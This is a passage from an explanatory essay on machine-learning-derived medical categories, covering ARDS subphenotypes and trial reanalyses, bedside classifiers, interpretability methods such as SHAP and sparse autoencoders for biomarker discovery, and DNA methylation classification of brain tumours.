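A small trial also exaggerates the interactions it detects. ALVEOLI's estimate of 16 points barely reached significance, so a true difference of 10 points could have reached it only if chance had inflated the estimate by more than half.

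### The same two subtypes, trial after trial

The San Francisco researchers first looked for subtypes separately in two trials, ALVEOLI and ARMA. From ARMA, they used 473 patients whose ventilators gave small breaths. In both trials, a model with two classes fitted significantly better than a model with one, and a third class brought no significant improvement. But another common index of fit kept improving up to five classes. The researchers chose two partly because the third class had only 46 patients in ARMA and four in ALVEOLI, which was a reasonable judgement call.

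Later trials gave similar results when researchers ran the analysis afresh on each:

| Trial | What it compared | Hyperinflammatory share | Deaths in 90 days, hyperinflammatory | Deaths in 90 days, hypoinflammatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA | Ventilator breath size | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| ALVEOLI | Ventilator pressure | 26% | 51% | 19% |
| FACTT | Less or more fluid | 27% | 45% | 22% |
| HARP-2 | Simvastatin or placebo | 35% | 47% | 22% |
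| ROSE | Early use of a muscle relaxant | 40% | 62% | 30% |

HARP-2 took place in the United Kingdom and Ireland, and its analysis used only 14 variables, compared with 35 or more in the earlier American trials. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, also found the two subtypes in patients outside trials.

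These subtypes have a better record of replication than the four sepsis groups. *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy* (Famous, Delucchi and colleagues, 2017) provides the most useful check. It developed a formula that predicted the FACTT patients' labels from three blood measurements, then applied it to ARMA and ALVEOLI, whose patients had already been labeled in separate analyses. The formula scored a randomly chosen hyperinflammatory patient higher than a randomly chosen hypoinflammatory one 94% of the time in ARMA and 91% in ALVEOLI. So the separate analyses had sorted individual patients in much the same way, rather than just producing groups with similar averages.

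Agreement between the analyses doesn't prove there is a gap between the subtypes, because each could be splitting one continuous range of inflammation in the same place. One group of researchers also did much of this work.

### Fluids, and a problem with the published result

FACTT randomly assigned 1,000 patients to a conservative (restricted) or liberal fluid strategy. Neither strategy reduced deaths overall. Before their reanalysis, Famous and colleagues predicted that liberal fluids would be worse for hyperinflammatory patients, who had signs of damage to the lining of their blood vessels and might leak more fluid into their lungs.

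They found what they had predicted. Among hyperinflammatory patients, 40% died within 90 days on conservative fluids and 50% on liberal fluids. Among hypoinflammatory patients, 26% died on conservative fluids and 18% on liberal fluids. The treatment effect differed between the groups by 18 percentage points, about the same as in ALVEOLI, but the evidence for this difference is much stronger (p = 0.0039) because FACTT was larger.

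Later sources disagree about which strategy helped which patients. The review *ARDS Subphenotypes* lists the same four percentages with the strategies swapped, so that hyperinflammatory patients do better on liberal fluids. The original paper's numbers don't fit the rest of the evidence about the trial, even though its abstract, table and discussion agree and an original paper is normally the source to trust. Its numbers imply that, in the whole trial, 28% of patients on conservative fluids and 25% of those on liberal fluids died within 60 days.

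Two other teams have reanalysed nearly all of the same patients, using different groups. The figures in *Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* give overall death rates of 25% on conservative fluids and 28% on liberal fluids. Those in *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* give 25% and 29%. Dividing patients differently can't change the trial's total number of deaths. The simplest explanation is that the 2017 paper swapped the two strategies and that the review is right.

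Exchanging the two fluid strategies would also remove an apparent conflict. In *Longitudinal phenotypes*, the sickest of three groups resembled the hyperinflammatory subtype, and 36% of its patients died on liberal fluids compared with 59% on conservative fluids. The paper calls this inconsistent with the finding by Famous and colleagues. In the other reanalysis, the group with the highest mortality also did better on liberal fluids, with 36% dying compared with 45% on conservative fluids. With the strategies exchanged, all three analyses favor liberal fluids for the sickest group.

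The size of the interaction and its p-value would stay the same, but the prediction would have failed. *Longitudinal phenotypes* explains the opposite result by arguing that very low blood pressure and acidic blood suggest these patients have too little blood in circulation and need fluid early. Both explanations sound sensible, so a plausible mechanism adds little to the evidence for an interaction.

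Doctors can't run a latent class analysis on one patient at the bedside, so a treatment difference that depends on that analysis is of little use until a practical test can reproduce it. Famous and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the full analysis with their three-measurement formula. The interaction kept the same direction but was no longer significant. The formula misclassified some patients, and missing measurements reduced the sample to 859.

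### Simvastatin, rosuvastatin and a muscle relaxant

Statins lower cholesterol but also reduce inflammation, so researchers hoped they would help in ARDS. The HARP-2 trial found no benefit from simvastatin in 540 patients. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin* (Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues, 2018) divided 539 of them into the hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory subtypes. Among hyperinflammatory patients, 32% of those on simvastatin had died by day 28, compared with 45% on placebo, and the survival curves differed significantly (p = 0.008). Among hypoinflammatory patients, 16–17% died whether they received simvastatin or placebo.

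The test comparing the drug's effects in the two subtypes was not significant (p = 0.14), so the trial does not establish that the drug works in only one of them, although the results look that way. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the two differ little. In HARP-2 they differed by about 13 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 29 points.

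Calfee and colleagues also reported that survival differed across the four combinations of subtype and treatment (p < 0.0001). That would probably have happened even if simvastatin had no effect, because hyperinflammatory patients die more often with either treatment. They argued that comparing survival curves within one subtype was still reasonable, given the drug's effects on inflammation and the earlier findings, but said that a new trial was needed before anyone treated patients on this basis. Eight years later, Reddy and colleagues listed simvastatin among the treatments for which a difference between the subtypes "has been demonstrated".

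SAILS had tested another statin, rosuvastatin, in ARDS caused by infection. The reanalysis, *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes* (2018), found the same two subtypes, but rosuvastatin did not work differently in them. This counts against the general idea that statins help hyperinflammatory patients by reducing inflammation. It doesn't refute the simvastatin result, because the two drugs may not be interchangeable.

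The subtypes also did not predict who would benefit from the muscle relaxant in ROSE. *Molecular Phenotypes of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome in the ROSE Trial* (Sinha, Neyton and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that the drug's effect on mortality differed by subtype, although hyperinflammatory patients were twice as likely to die as other patients. This is the clearest case in ARDS of subtypes that replicate and predict death but do not help doctors choose a treatment.

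### How much a reanalysis can prove

Reanalysing a randomised trial has a major advantage over comparing patients whose doctors chose their treatment, because chance alone decided which treatment each patient received. This is also true within each subtype, since the researchers defined the subtypes using only measurements taken before treatment began. However, the trial's designers did not plan for the comparison, and those who reanalyse the trial can choose among many possible comparisons.

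Researchers can vary the number of groups, the measurements that define them, the outcome and the treatment. For example, FACTT compared types of catheter as well as approaches to fluids, and Famous and colleagues tested both comparisons against deaths at 60 days, deaths at 90 days and days alive without a ventilator. Only the two tests of fluids against deaths were significant, and these are nearly the same test. The San Francisco group was more disciplined than most because it used the same method each time and stated its hypotheses beforehand. Still, readers can't know how many other teams looked for subtypes in the same public trial data, found nothing and didn't publish.

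When power is low, a larger share of significant results are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 proposed interactions, 100 of which are real, and each trial has the same one in five chance of detecting a real interaction as ALVEOLI had. They will find about 20 of the real interactions. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, they will also get significant results for about 45 of the 900 false ones, so fewer than a third of their significant results will be real. A p-value of 0.0039 is considerably more convincing than one of 0.049, but neither replaces a second trial of the same treatment.

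*Comparison of machine learning clustering algorithms for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effect* (Sinha, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) examined how far the findings depend on the algorithm by applying nine algorithms to three ARDS trials. Five, including latent class analysis and k-means, were unsupervised, meaning that they grouped patients without using outcomes. The other four were supervised, so they could use outcomes to look for groups that responded differently to treatment. None of the nine found a difference in treatment response between groups in all three trials.

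This doesn't necessarily count against the algorithms, because the treatment in one of the trials might have the same effect on everyone, and a good method should then find nothing. But it means a team could get a different answer by choosing a different algorithm. If a team tried nine unrelated groupings on a trial with no real interaction, there would be a 37% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05. The real figure is probably lower, since different algorithms often group patients in similar ways, but it is well above 5%.

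### A bedside test

Doctors can use a subtype to choose a treatment only if they can identify it in time. Latent class analysis requires data from a whole population of patients, so Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of Parsimonious Algorithms to Classify ARDS Phenotypes*, developed short formulas that need only a few measurements. The usual laboratory tests for inflammatory proteins also take too long, so the PHIND study combined one of these formulas with a machine that measures two of the proteins in about an hour. The formula uses these two measurements and bicarbonate, which is low when the blood is acidic, to calculate the probability that a patient is hyperinflammatory. PHIND classified everyone with a probability of at least 0.5 as hyperinflammatory.

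Reddy and colleagues recruited patients in 30 intensive care units in the United Kingdom and Ireland between 2019 and 2023. They classified 490 people with ARDS, 89 as hyperinflammatory and 401 as hypoinflammatory, and the test failed for technical reasons in another 22. Within 60 days, 51% of the hyperinflammatory patients with known outcomes had died, compared with 28% of the hypoinflammatory patients. After adjustment for age, sex, hospital, general severity and oxygen levels, hyperinflammatory patients still had 2.3 times the odds of dying. The label therefore adds some prognostic information to a standard severity score.

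PHIND shows that hospitals can run the test quickly and that the result predicts death. It gives no evidence about which treatments work in either subtype, because the researchers observed patients and did not assign treatments. It also could not test whether the subtypes exist, because a formula with a cut-off, like the nearest-centroid rule, gives every patient a label. Reddy and colleagues say that membership is probably a continuum and that their cut-off is arbitrary. An alternative cut-off of 0.274 would move a patient with a probability of 0.4 from one subtype to the other.

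Only 18% of patients were hyperinflammatory, which was also lower than the 26–40% in earlier studies. PHIND included some less severely ill patients who were not on ventilators, and the machine labelled fewer people hyperinflammatory than the standard laboratory method did. Timing may also have mattered, because the study accepted patients up to 72 hours after ARDS began and levels of inflammatory proteins can fall quickly. Some patients may have been hyperinflammatory a day or two earlier. If so, the same patient tested two days apart might get different labels and perhaps different treatment advice. The researchers suggest that future trials of treatments for the hyperinflammatory subtype recruit within 48 hours.

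Randox, which makes the machine, paid for part of the study, although the paper states that the funder had no role in its design or analysis.

### Randomising within each subtype

The direct way to test for an interaction is to classify patients first and then assign treatments at random within each subtype. PANTHER, a trial that subtypes patients rapidly at the bedside, has this design. It is an adaptive platform trial, so researchers can test several treatments under one protocol and change the trial as results come in. It is also a phase 2 trial, which looks for signs that a drug works before researchers commit to a larger study. Patients and doctors know which treatment each patient receives, but this is less of a problem when the outcome is death than when it is a symptom.

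Such a trial avoids several weaknesses of the reanalyses because the investigators define the subtypes and choose the comparison before they see any outcomes, and they assign patients to subtypes with a test that doctors could use. TriMaster gave each diabetes patient every drug in turn, but investigators can't do that in ARDS because it is an emergency and many patients die.

Testing for an interaction still requires many patients. If only 18% are hyperinflammatory, as in PHIND, a trial that enrols patients regardless of subtype needs nearly seven times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Recruiting equal numbers from each subtype would reduce this to four times, but the trial would have to wait for enough hyperinflammatory patients. A trial that enrols only hyperinflammatory patients would need fewer people. It can show whether a drug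 works in them, but not whether the subtype matters, because the drug might help the other patients just as much.

If PANTHER shows an interaction, doctors will have a good reason to use the test, whether or not there is a gap between the subtypes. Reddy and colleagues expect the best cut-off to vary with the treatment, which would be odd if the subtypes were two sharply separate diseases. Investigators could test whether the size of the benefit varies with the formula's probability within each subtype as well as between them.

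PANTHER began recruiting in November 2025, about four months before the PHIND results appeared in March 2026.

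## Testing whether experts can recognise and explain the category

A trial could show that a drug works in one group found by machine learning and not in another, even if no doctor could say how the groups differ. Most doctors would want to know more before relying on such groups, and they often say that a category should be "interpretable". This can mean that they want a description of a typical member, that they want to recognise members themselves without running the model, or that they want to know why the group exists. A category can meet some of these demands but not others. For example, the delta subtype of sepsis has a clear description, and three blood tests can identify its members fairly accurately, but it has no known cause that sets it apart from the rest of sepsis.

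### Describing the groups with SHAP

Researchers often describe new subtypes with a chart that ranks the measurements by importance. A popular way to make one is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The researchers first cluster the patients and train a second model to predict each patient's cluster from the same measurements. SHAP then divides each prediction among the measurements. If there are two, the credit for the first is

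$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big]$$

where $v$ is the second model's average output when it has only the measurements in brackets, and $\varnothing$ means that it has none. The formula averages the effect of adding the first measurement before the second and the effect of adding it afterwards.

Suppose the patients fill MacQueen's disk evenly, with no groups, and k-means cuts it into left and right halves. The second model outputs 1 for patients on the right and 0 for those on the left, so its average output is 0.5 when neither measurement is known. For a patient on the right, knowing only the horizontal measurement raises this average to 1, while knowing only the vertical one leaves it at 0.5. SHAP therefore gives the horizontal measurement a credit of 0.5 and the vertical one none. If k-means had started from different points and cut the disk into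 top and bottom halves, the vertical measurement would have received all the credit.

Both charts would correctly describe how the algorithm assigned the patients. But two well-separated groups, one on the left and one on the right, would produce the same chart as the first cut of the disk, so a feature-importance chart can't show that the groups are real.

Other importance measures have the same limitation. *Longwise Cluster Analysis for the Prediction of COVID-19 Severity* (2022) divides hospital patients into three clusters with death rates of 1.6%, 14.4% and 37.4%. It ranks the variables by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does when one variable's values are shuffled among the patients. White blood cell counts, a liver enzyme, clotting time and urea contributed most, and the first 24 hours mattered more than any later period. The ranking shows which tests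 decided the grouping, but it could look the same if the algorithm had simply cut one range of severity into three.

These charts are more useful for exposing a bad category than for supporting a good one. If the most important variable were the hospital, or whether a doctor had ordered a particular test, researchers would have good reason to suspect that the clusters reflected local habits.

### Tumour cells next to fat

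After studying examples, doctors can recognise some machine-made categories without a chart or a formula. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights, to predict survival from tissue slides. They used 3,652 cases of stage II or III colorectal cancer from Graz in Austria. They trained the network on slides and survival times without specifying which tumour features to use. In two sets of cases kept out of its development, it had an AUC of 0.70 and 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that about 70% of the time, it gave a higher risk score to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who did not.

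Tumour stage, grade and other standard features explained only 18% of the variation in the risk scores. To find out what else the network was using, the team cut the slides into small square patches. A separate network, trained on ordinary photographs, turned each patch into a point, with similar-looking patches close together. The team then grouped 100,000 patches using k-means, tried between 10 and 500 clusters, and chose 200, which best accounted for the risk scores. They used the clusters to describe the scores, without claiming that tumours contain 200 kinds of tissue. Together, the clusters explained 73% of the variation in one set of cases and 80% in the other.

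Patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster. Patches showing cancer in blood or lymph vessels, a danger sign that pathologists already use, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who looked at examples from the top cluster saw small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which the team named the tumour adipose feature. The share of a tumour's patches in this cluster predicted survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, almost as well as the whole network. The feature also predicted survival among tumours that had grown to the same depth, which suggests it was not just a sign that a tumour had grown deep enough to reach fat.

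Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to recognise the feature. Two tissue pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which came from the cluster. The pathologists matched the clustering algorithm's labels 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Because the patches were evenly split, these scores correspond to kappas of 0.74 to 0.91. The test measured only whether people could reproduce the algorithm's category, and all five participants co-authored the paper.

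### Scoring the feature in new patients

Judging a patient is harder than judging single patches, because a pathologist has to search many slides and decide how much of the feature matters. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested this harder task on 258 consecutive cases of stage II or III colon cancer from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience in digestive diseases trained on the earlier examples. They then examined every tumour slide with an ordinary microscope, without knowing how the patients had fared. Each scored the feature as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

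The pathologists gave the same score in 72% of cases. When they only had to separate widespread cases from all others, they agreed in 90% (kappa 0.69). L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with agreement on two signs that pathologists already use. Published kappas range from 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, but only from 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer in blood or lymph vessels on standard slides. After resolving their disagreements, the pathologists had found the feature in 120 cases, and it was widespread in 63 of them.

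The survival results were more mixed. The team had decided in advance to count the feature as present if it was in several places or widespread. After adjustment for stage, the hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.55 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer itself, which the original network had learned to predict, it was 1.86 but not statistically significant (0.95 to 3.62). Only 36 patients had a recorded death from the cancer, so the study had little power to detect a difference in this outcome.

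The evidence was clearer for widespread cases, with significant hazard ratios of 1.87 for death from any cause and 2.29 for death from the cancer. Patients who had the feature in only one or several places did no worse than those without it. The researchers describe the risk as depending on how much of the feature is present, but it looks more like a threshold. Grouping patients who had it in several places with the widespread cases probably weakened the main result. Widespread cases still had a higher death rate after adjustment for age, tumour grade and several other known predictors, but most patients lacked data on mismatch repair, a genetic property of tumours that might affect the comparison.

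This is good evidence that experts can learn a machine's category and use it without the machine, but it comes from only one hospital and two pathologists. Google, whose researchers led the original work, also helped design and analyse the study and partly funded it.

### Pathologists who found it by eye

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described a nearly identical sign without machine learning. They called it SARIFA, for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour has it if a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells at its advancing edge directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. It is also associated with worse survival.

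The agreement is strong evidence because the network and the pathologist tend to make different mistakes. A network may pick up quirks of staining or scanning that happen to correlate with survival at one hospital, which a pathologist would probably ignore. A pathologist may remember a few striking cases or see what a theory has led her to expect, but the network was not given a theory about fat. These different mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same unusual arrangement of cells. If a second algorithm had grouped the patches in the same way, the agreement would have been weaker evidence, because any fault in the images could have affected both algorithms.

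Pathologists have described many signs of a poor outlook in this cancer, so the network's top cluster had a fair chance of resembling one of them. The match would be even stronger evidence if the Augsburg sign had been the only candidate. The sign and the cluster were also both found by looking for signs of poor survival on slides with the same stain. The match supports the link with survival, but it doesn't show that tumours with the sign are a separate kind of cancer.

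Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, measured the overlap by checking the patches published with the 2021 study:

| Patches | Number checked | Number with SARIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the centroid of the machine's cluster | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| All patches from the cluster, including those 25 | 175 | 117 (67%) |
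| Patches from outside the cluster | 125 | 0 |

These counts give a kappa of about 0.63. Every patch with SARIFA was in the machine's cluster, but a third of the patches in that cluster lacked it. In those patches, a strip of other tissue often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. In a few, the algorithm had apparently misclassified inflammation or nerve cells as cancer. The human definition is therefore narrower and more exact. The comparison was less independent than the discoveries, because Reitsam's co-authors included members of both teams and the published patches already carried the machine's labels.

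The difference between the definitions may matter. Among 138 tumours without SARIFA in a public American database, 45 still had tumour cells close to fat, but these patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the other 93. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. This is plausible, but the groups were small and overall survival tended to be worse in the 45. They also note that nobody has set a cut-off for how close the tumour cells must be to the fat. Like high blood pressure, the machine's category has no sharp boundary, even though people can recognise clear cases.

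Neither sign has an established explanation. One idea is that tumour cells get energy from the fat they touch. Two genes that help cells handle fat, FABP4 and CD36, were more active in tumours with either sign, and high activity was associated with worse outcomes on most measures. However, these tests used whole pieces of tissue, and fat cells also use both genes, so a sample with more fat would show more activity even if the tumour cells had not changed. Wulczyn and colleagues had suggested other possibilities, including obesity and an irregular tumour edge.

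### Sex in photographs of the retina

Experts have had less success with a cue that networks use to predict sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists had no reason to think this was possible, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that they can't do it better than chance. Yet in 2018 a Google team's network achieved an AUC of 0.97. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached 0.93 with photographs of about 85,000 people, using software that requires no programming.

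Researchers have tried to find the cue with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The maps mainly highlight the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the fovea at the centre of vision. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not what information it uses from them. Measurements that people can name, such as vessel angles, disc shape and colour, do worse than the networks. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), a combination of such measurements had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

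In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on several thousand photographs of healthy eyes and used heat maps to find which parts of the images influenced the networks. They also used a network to alter images to look more male or more female. The male versions gained thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. The researchers derived 14 measurements from these pictures, rather than treating the pictures as explanations, and tested these measurements on 100 new photographs. They then retested the nine that differed between the sexes on another 400.

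Five differences between men and women held up. Men had a darker area around the optic disc, vessel networks with more branches, more junctions and greater total length, and more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina. All five differences were small, at 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who guessed sex from the number of junctions would be right about 56% of the time. Even if the five differences were unrelated, combining them would give an AUC of only about 0.65, and three of them measure much the same thing. An AUC of 0.65 is close to the lower of the two scores of the simple network the team examined (0.66 and 0.73), but far below 0.97. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction as elusive.

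Experts can't see sex in the retina, but it is a real category with a well-understood biological basis. A new disease subtype may also be real even if experts can't see it, and neuropathologists have accepted tumour classes that no one can see under a microscope. But when no one knows which cue a model uses, it is hard to predict where the model will fail. In photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, Korot's model identified sex correctly in 85% of eyes with a healthy fovea but only 69% of those with disease there. The team learned this by testing the model on diseased eyes, not from an explanation of how it worked.

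### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

A model's cue can be easier to name when its input is a set of measurements that biologists already understand. Goodfire, which makes tools for inspecting AI models, and its partner Prima Mente reported such a case in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a network with 7 billion adjustable weights that learned from human DNA sequences and their methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. The company had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

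The researchers looked for the cue with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They traced the diagnosis back through these features and found nine that accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

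Goodfire and Prima Mente then tested the idea without Pleiades. They summarised fragment length in seven ways in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. From a cohort of 81 people, about half with Alzheimer's disease, they repeatedly drew random samples and kept the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90% of them. A simple formula combined these 11 measurements into a score. The researchers did the same with measurements of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA had come from, and tested all the formulas on a second cohort of 25 people:

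| Measurements used | AUC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Choosing 11 measurements from 2,478 in 81 people could easily produce a formula that fits only those people, as happened with brain connections in depression. The second cohort provides a check on this because it wasn't used to choose the measurements. Fragment length seems to carry some information about the disease, but 25 people are too few to show how much. The intervals also overlap too much to establish that fragment length works better than methylation.

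Confounding is a bigger concern. Something other than the disease, such as how laboratories handled the blood, might have caused the difference in fragment length between patients and healthy people. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells can break down and release long pieces of DNA. The researchers had matched patients and controls for age and sex in the first cohort, and the second cohort differed from the first in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. A confounder could explain the result only if it were present in both cohorts, which is possible.

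The formula did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which the companies take as a sign that it may be specific to Alzheimer's. This doesn't rule out confounding, because a formula that relied on a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably also fail to detect Parkinson's.

Cells wind their DNA around protein spools, each holding about 147 letters of the code, and the spools partly determine where the DNA breaks when a cell dies. Many of the selected measurements counted fragments shorter than this, so a possible mechanism is that the disease disturbs the way cells package DNA. Goodfire accepts that only experiments can settle whether it does. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, its undated page for customers, describes the markers as still undergoing experimental validation. Pleiades is in a clinical study at 15 British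 sites, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, but that study could succeed even if the fragment-length explanation were wrong.

### Whether medicine should demand an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not insist on explanations from a model that performs well. Medicine has often worked without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how diseases work are often incomplete or wrong, so London prefers careful tests of a model's accuracy for a specific use. In the reanalyses of fluid treatment in lung failure, two teams offered sensible explanations for opposite results, which supports his distrust of theories.

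In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations of a model's individual decisions a "false hope". A heat map of a chest X-ray may highlight a patch of lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. The three researchers recommended testing a model thoroughly inside and outside the hospital where it was built, and warned against making explainability a requirement.

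Newer work has partly answered the criticism by relying less on explanations. Delavari and colleagues accept that heat maps are ambiguous and use them only to generate hypotheses, which they then test on new images. Goodfire describes its method as a way to decide which of many possible signals to investigate first. Neither approach requires a doctor to trust an explanation of a single patient's result. This seems to be the right use of such tools, because a misleading heat map then leads to a wasted experiment instead of a wrong diagnosis.

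An explanation is still useful, because a test covers only the conditions in which it was run, and doctors who know the cue can anticipate problems in conditions that nobody has tried. A hospital that knew its Alzheimer's test depended on fragment length would recheck the test before changing how it stored blood. Explanations can also suggest treatments. Reitsam and colleagues propose drugs that block FABP4 or CD36, which a risk score alone could not have suggested.

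How much explanation a category needs depends on what researchers claim about it. A randomised trial can show that a category helps doctors choose a treatment even if nobody can explain it, but researchers who claim to have found a distinct disease need evidence of its cause.

In *Good things come in threes* (*JAMIA Open*), Lisik, De Kok and colleagues (2026) report finding no existing guidelines for judging whether patient groups produced by machine learning are useful in the clinic. They propose a framework with three parts: clinical relevance, stability and generalisability, and ease of identification. The last part is close to a test of whether doctors can recognise members of a group without the model. The framework doesn't require an explanation of why a group exists or evidence of a gap between groups, so a category like high blood pressure, which has no such gap, would do well.

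## How a machine-derived category becomes an official diagnosis

Most machine-derived subtypes remain proposals, but two sets have entered ordinary medical practice. Neuropathologists now diagnose some brain tumours using classes found by clustering, and cancer specialists choose breast cancer treatments partly by subtypes first identified as branches on a clustering tree.

Brain tumours were a promising place to start because pathologists looking at the same slide often disagree about which of the about 100 recognised kinds a patient has. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the list of kinds that pathologists use internationally, so a new kind becomes official when the list's editors add it.

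### Clustering tumours by DNA methylation

A tumour's methylation pattern partly reflects the type of cell it grew from and partly the changes that made the cell cancerous. Cell types and mutations are often distinct from one another, so there was a biological reason to expect separate groups. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, collected tumours of nearly every kind on the WHO list, with at least eight cases per group. They clustered the tumours within each kind, to see whether it split, and across kinds that look alike, to see whether they merged. After several rounds they had 82 classes:

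| Relation to the WHO list at the time | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Same as one WHO kind | 29 |
| Subgroup of one WHO kind | 29 |
| Combines tumours of different WHO grades | 8 |
| Boundaries cut across WHO kinds | 11 |
| Not on the list | 5 |

Clustering recovered much of what pathologists already believed. This is reassuring, but some of the agreement arose because the team used the existing diagnoses to decide which tumours to cluster together. The groups were also stable when the researchers left out random samples, but clusters drawn in a single elliptical cloud of data with no real groups would pass that test too.

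### A rule that can decline to answer

The researchers added nine classes of non-tumour and control tissue, giving 2,801 samples in 91 classes, and used them to train a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to methylation at particular sites, then assigns a class. The researchers built 10,000 trees from different random selections of samples and sites so that the trees would make different errors, and combined their votes to classify each new tumour.

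A share of votes is not a probability, and 60% of the votes can mean different things for different classes. A second model therefore converts the votes into calibrated scores $p_1,\dots,p_{91}$, which add up to 1. If the calibration is right, about one in ten tumours with a top score near 0.9 will be in the wrong class. The rule is then

$$\text{class}=\begin{cases}\text{the class with the highest } p_c & \text{if that score is at least } 0.9\\ \text{no match} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

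A tumour's scores are added together within each of eight families of closely related classes. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, that scores 0.6 for one subclass and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. The total of 0.93 is high enough to classify the tumour as a glioblastoma. The tumour is also assigned to the first subclass, because a subclass needs a score of only 0.5, a cut-off the team admits it chose arbitrarily.

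The threshold of 0.9 was also a judgement. In the reference samples, 0.84 best balanced missed and false matches, and about 0.96 eliminated false matches. The team chose a value in between.

The option to return "no match" is an advantage over the nearest-centroid rule for sepsis, which assigns every patient to a class. But a high score doesn't show that a gap separates the classes, since a random forest could also learn to tell apart the two halves of MacQueen's disk, which have no gap between them.

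To estimate the error rate, the researchers repeatedly trained the forest on two-thirds of the samples and tested it on the rest. It misclassified 4.3%, or 1.1% when they didn't count confusion between classes in the same family. These figures measure how well the forest reproduces the team's own labels. For some of the new classes no other diagnostic method existed, so the researchers had no independent diagnoses to compare its results with.

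### Results in 1,104 patients

The researchers next ran the classifier alongside ordinary diagnosis. Pathologists examined each tumour, with the standard molecular tests, before they knew its methylation class.

| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and pathologists agreed | 838 | 76% |
| They disagreed, and the pathologists changed the diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
| They disagreed, and the pathologists kept the diagnosis | 10 | 1% |
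| No match | 127 | 12% |

When the two disagreed, the team re-examined the tissue and did further genetic tests. The new diagnosis changed the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is likely to be, in 92 of the 129 cases, raising it in 53 and lowering it in 39. Five other centres changed 12% of their diagnoses after using the classifier, ranging from 6% to 25% between centres.

The series contained many rare and difficult cases, so the 12% figure should not be read as the error rate for brain tumour diagnoses in general. The re-examination also favoured the classifier somewhat. Reviewers knew there was a disagreement to resolve, and nobody re-examined the 838 agreed cases in the same way, so errors shared by pathologists and the classifier would have gone unnoticed. Still, the extra genetic tests were a separate source of evidence, and they supported the classifier in all but ten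 cases.

### One class on its way to the WHO list

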